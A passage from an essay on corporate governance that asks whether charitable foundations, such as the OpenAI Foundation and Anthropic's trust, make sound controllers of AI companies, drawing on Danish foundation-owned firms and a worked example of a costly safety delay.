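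Ending control when the owner's stake falls below a set level would punish a charity for selling shares to pay for grants. Replacing directors who have lost their judgment would make more sense than ending the charity's control. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the Carlsberg Foundation's whole board, so it can replace directors without giving control to investors. A similar body could appoint some of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

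### A controller that cannot keep the gains

Whether the case against dual-class stock applies to charitable owners depends on the private benefit, B. A foundation has no personal spending to fund and no heirs to leave the company to. If B is zero, B > α × L is never true for a plan that loses money, and even a tiny economic stake gives the foundation a reason to reject the plan.

The Danish record supports this view. The companies in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had belonged to foundations for an average of roughly 40 years, and foundation-owned companies were still about as profitable as others. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors can come to see themselves as the founder's heirs and take pride in the company's success. Even Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, outperformed its industry over the four years around the abandoned sale, and they cite this as evidence against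 the claim that such control is inefficient.

The opposite view is that the people who run a foundation can benefit personally from control. A director may enjoy the status, stay loyal to friends in management or run a business that sells to the company. Without a profit motive, directors can also become careless, as happened at the Danish banks. A foundation's directors might be less tempted than a founder to take money from the company, but they also lose less if they let it decline.

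A charitable owner can also value public benefits that investors don't. Suppose a six-month safety delay would cost an AI company $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, with 22% of the value, would lose $2.2 billion, so it should support the delay if it thinks the safety gain is worth more than $2.2 billion to the public. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing and could support the delay for any gain. A decision-maker who gave investors' losses full weight would require a gain of more than $10 billion.

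By this calculation, Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument also applies to a charitable owner, because an owner with a small stake may impose large costs on investors for a small public benefit. But a board that cares only about investors makes the opposite mistake and ignores harm that the company won't have to pay for. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, as both companies say, the second mistake could do far more harm. That is a good reason to accept a wide control gap in an AI company, even if it would be a bad idea at a software company with ordinary risks.

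The foundation-owned companies in these studies make beer, hearing aids, insulin and paint, and their foundations succeed when the companies survive and earn money. None of these companies has had to decide whether to stop its most profitable product. An AI company's charitable owner might face that decision, with only days to make it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needed about six months to replace a board, even with more than three quarters of the votes.
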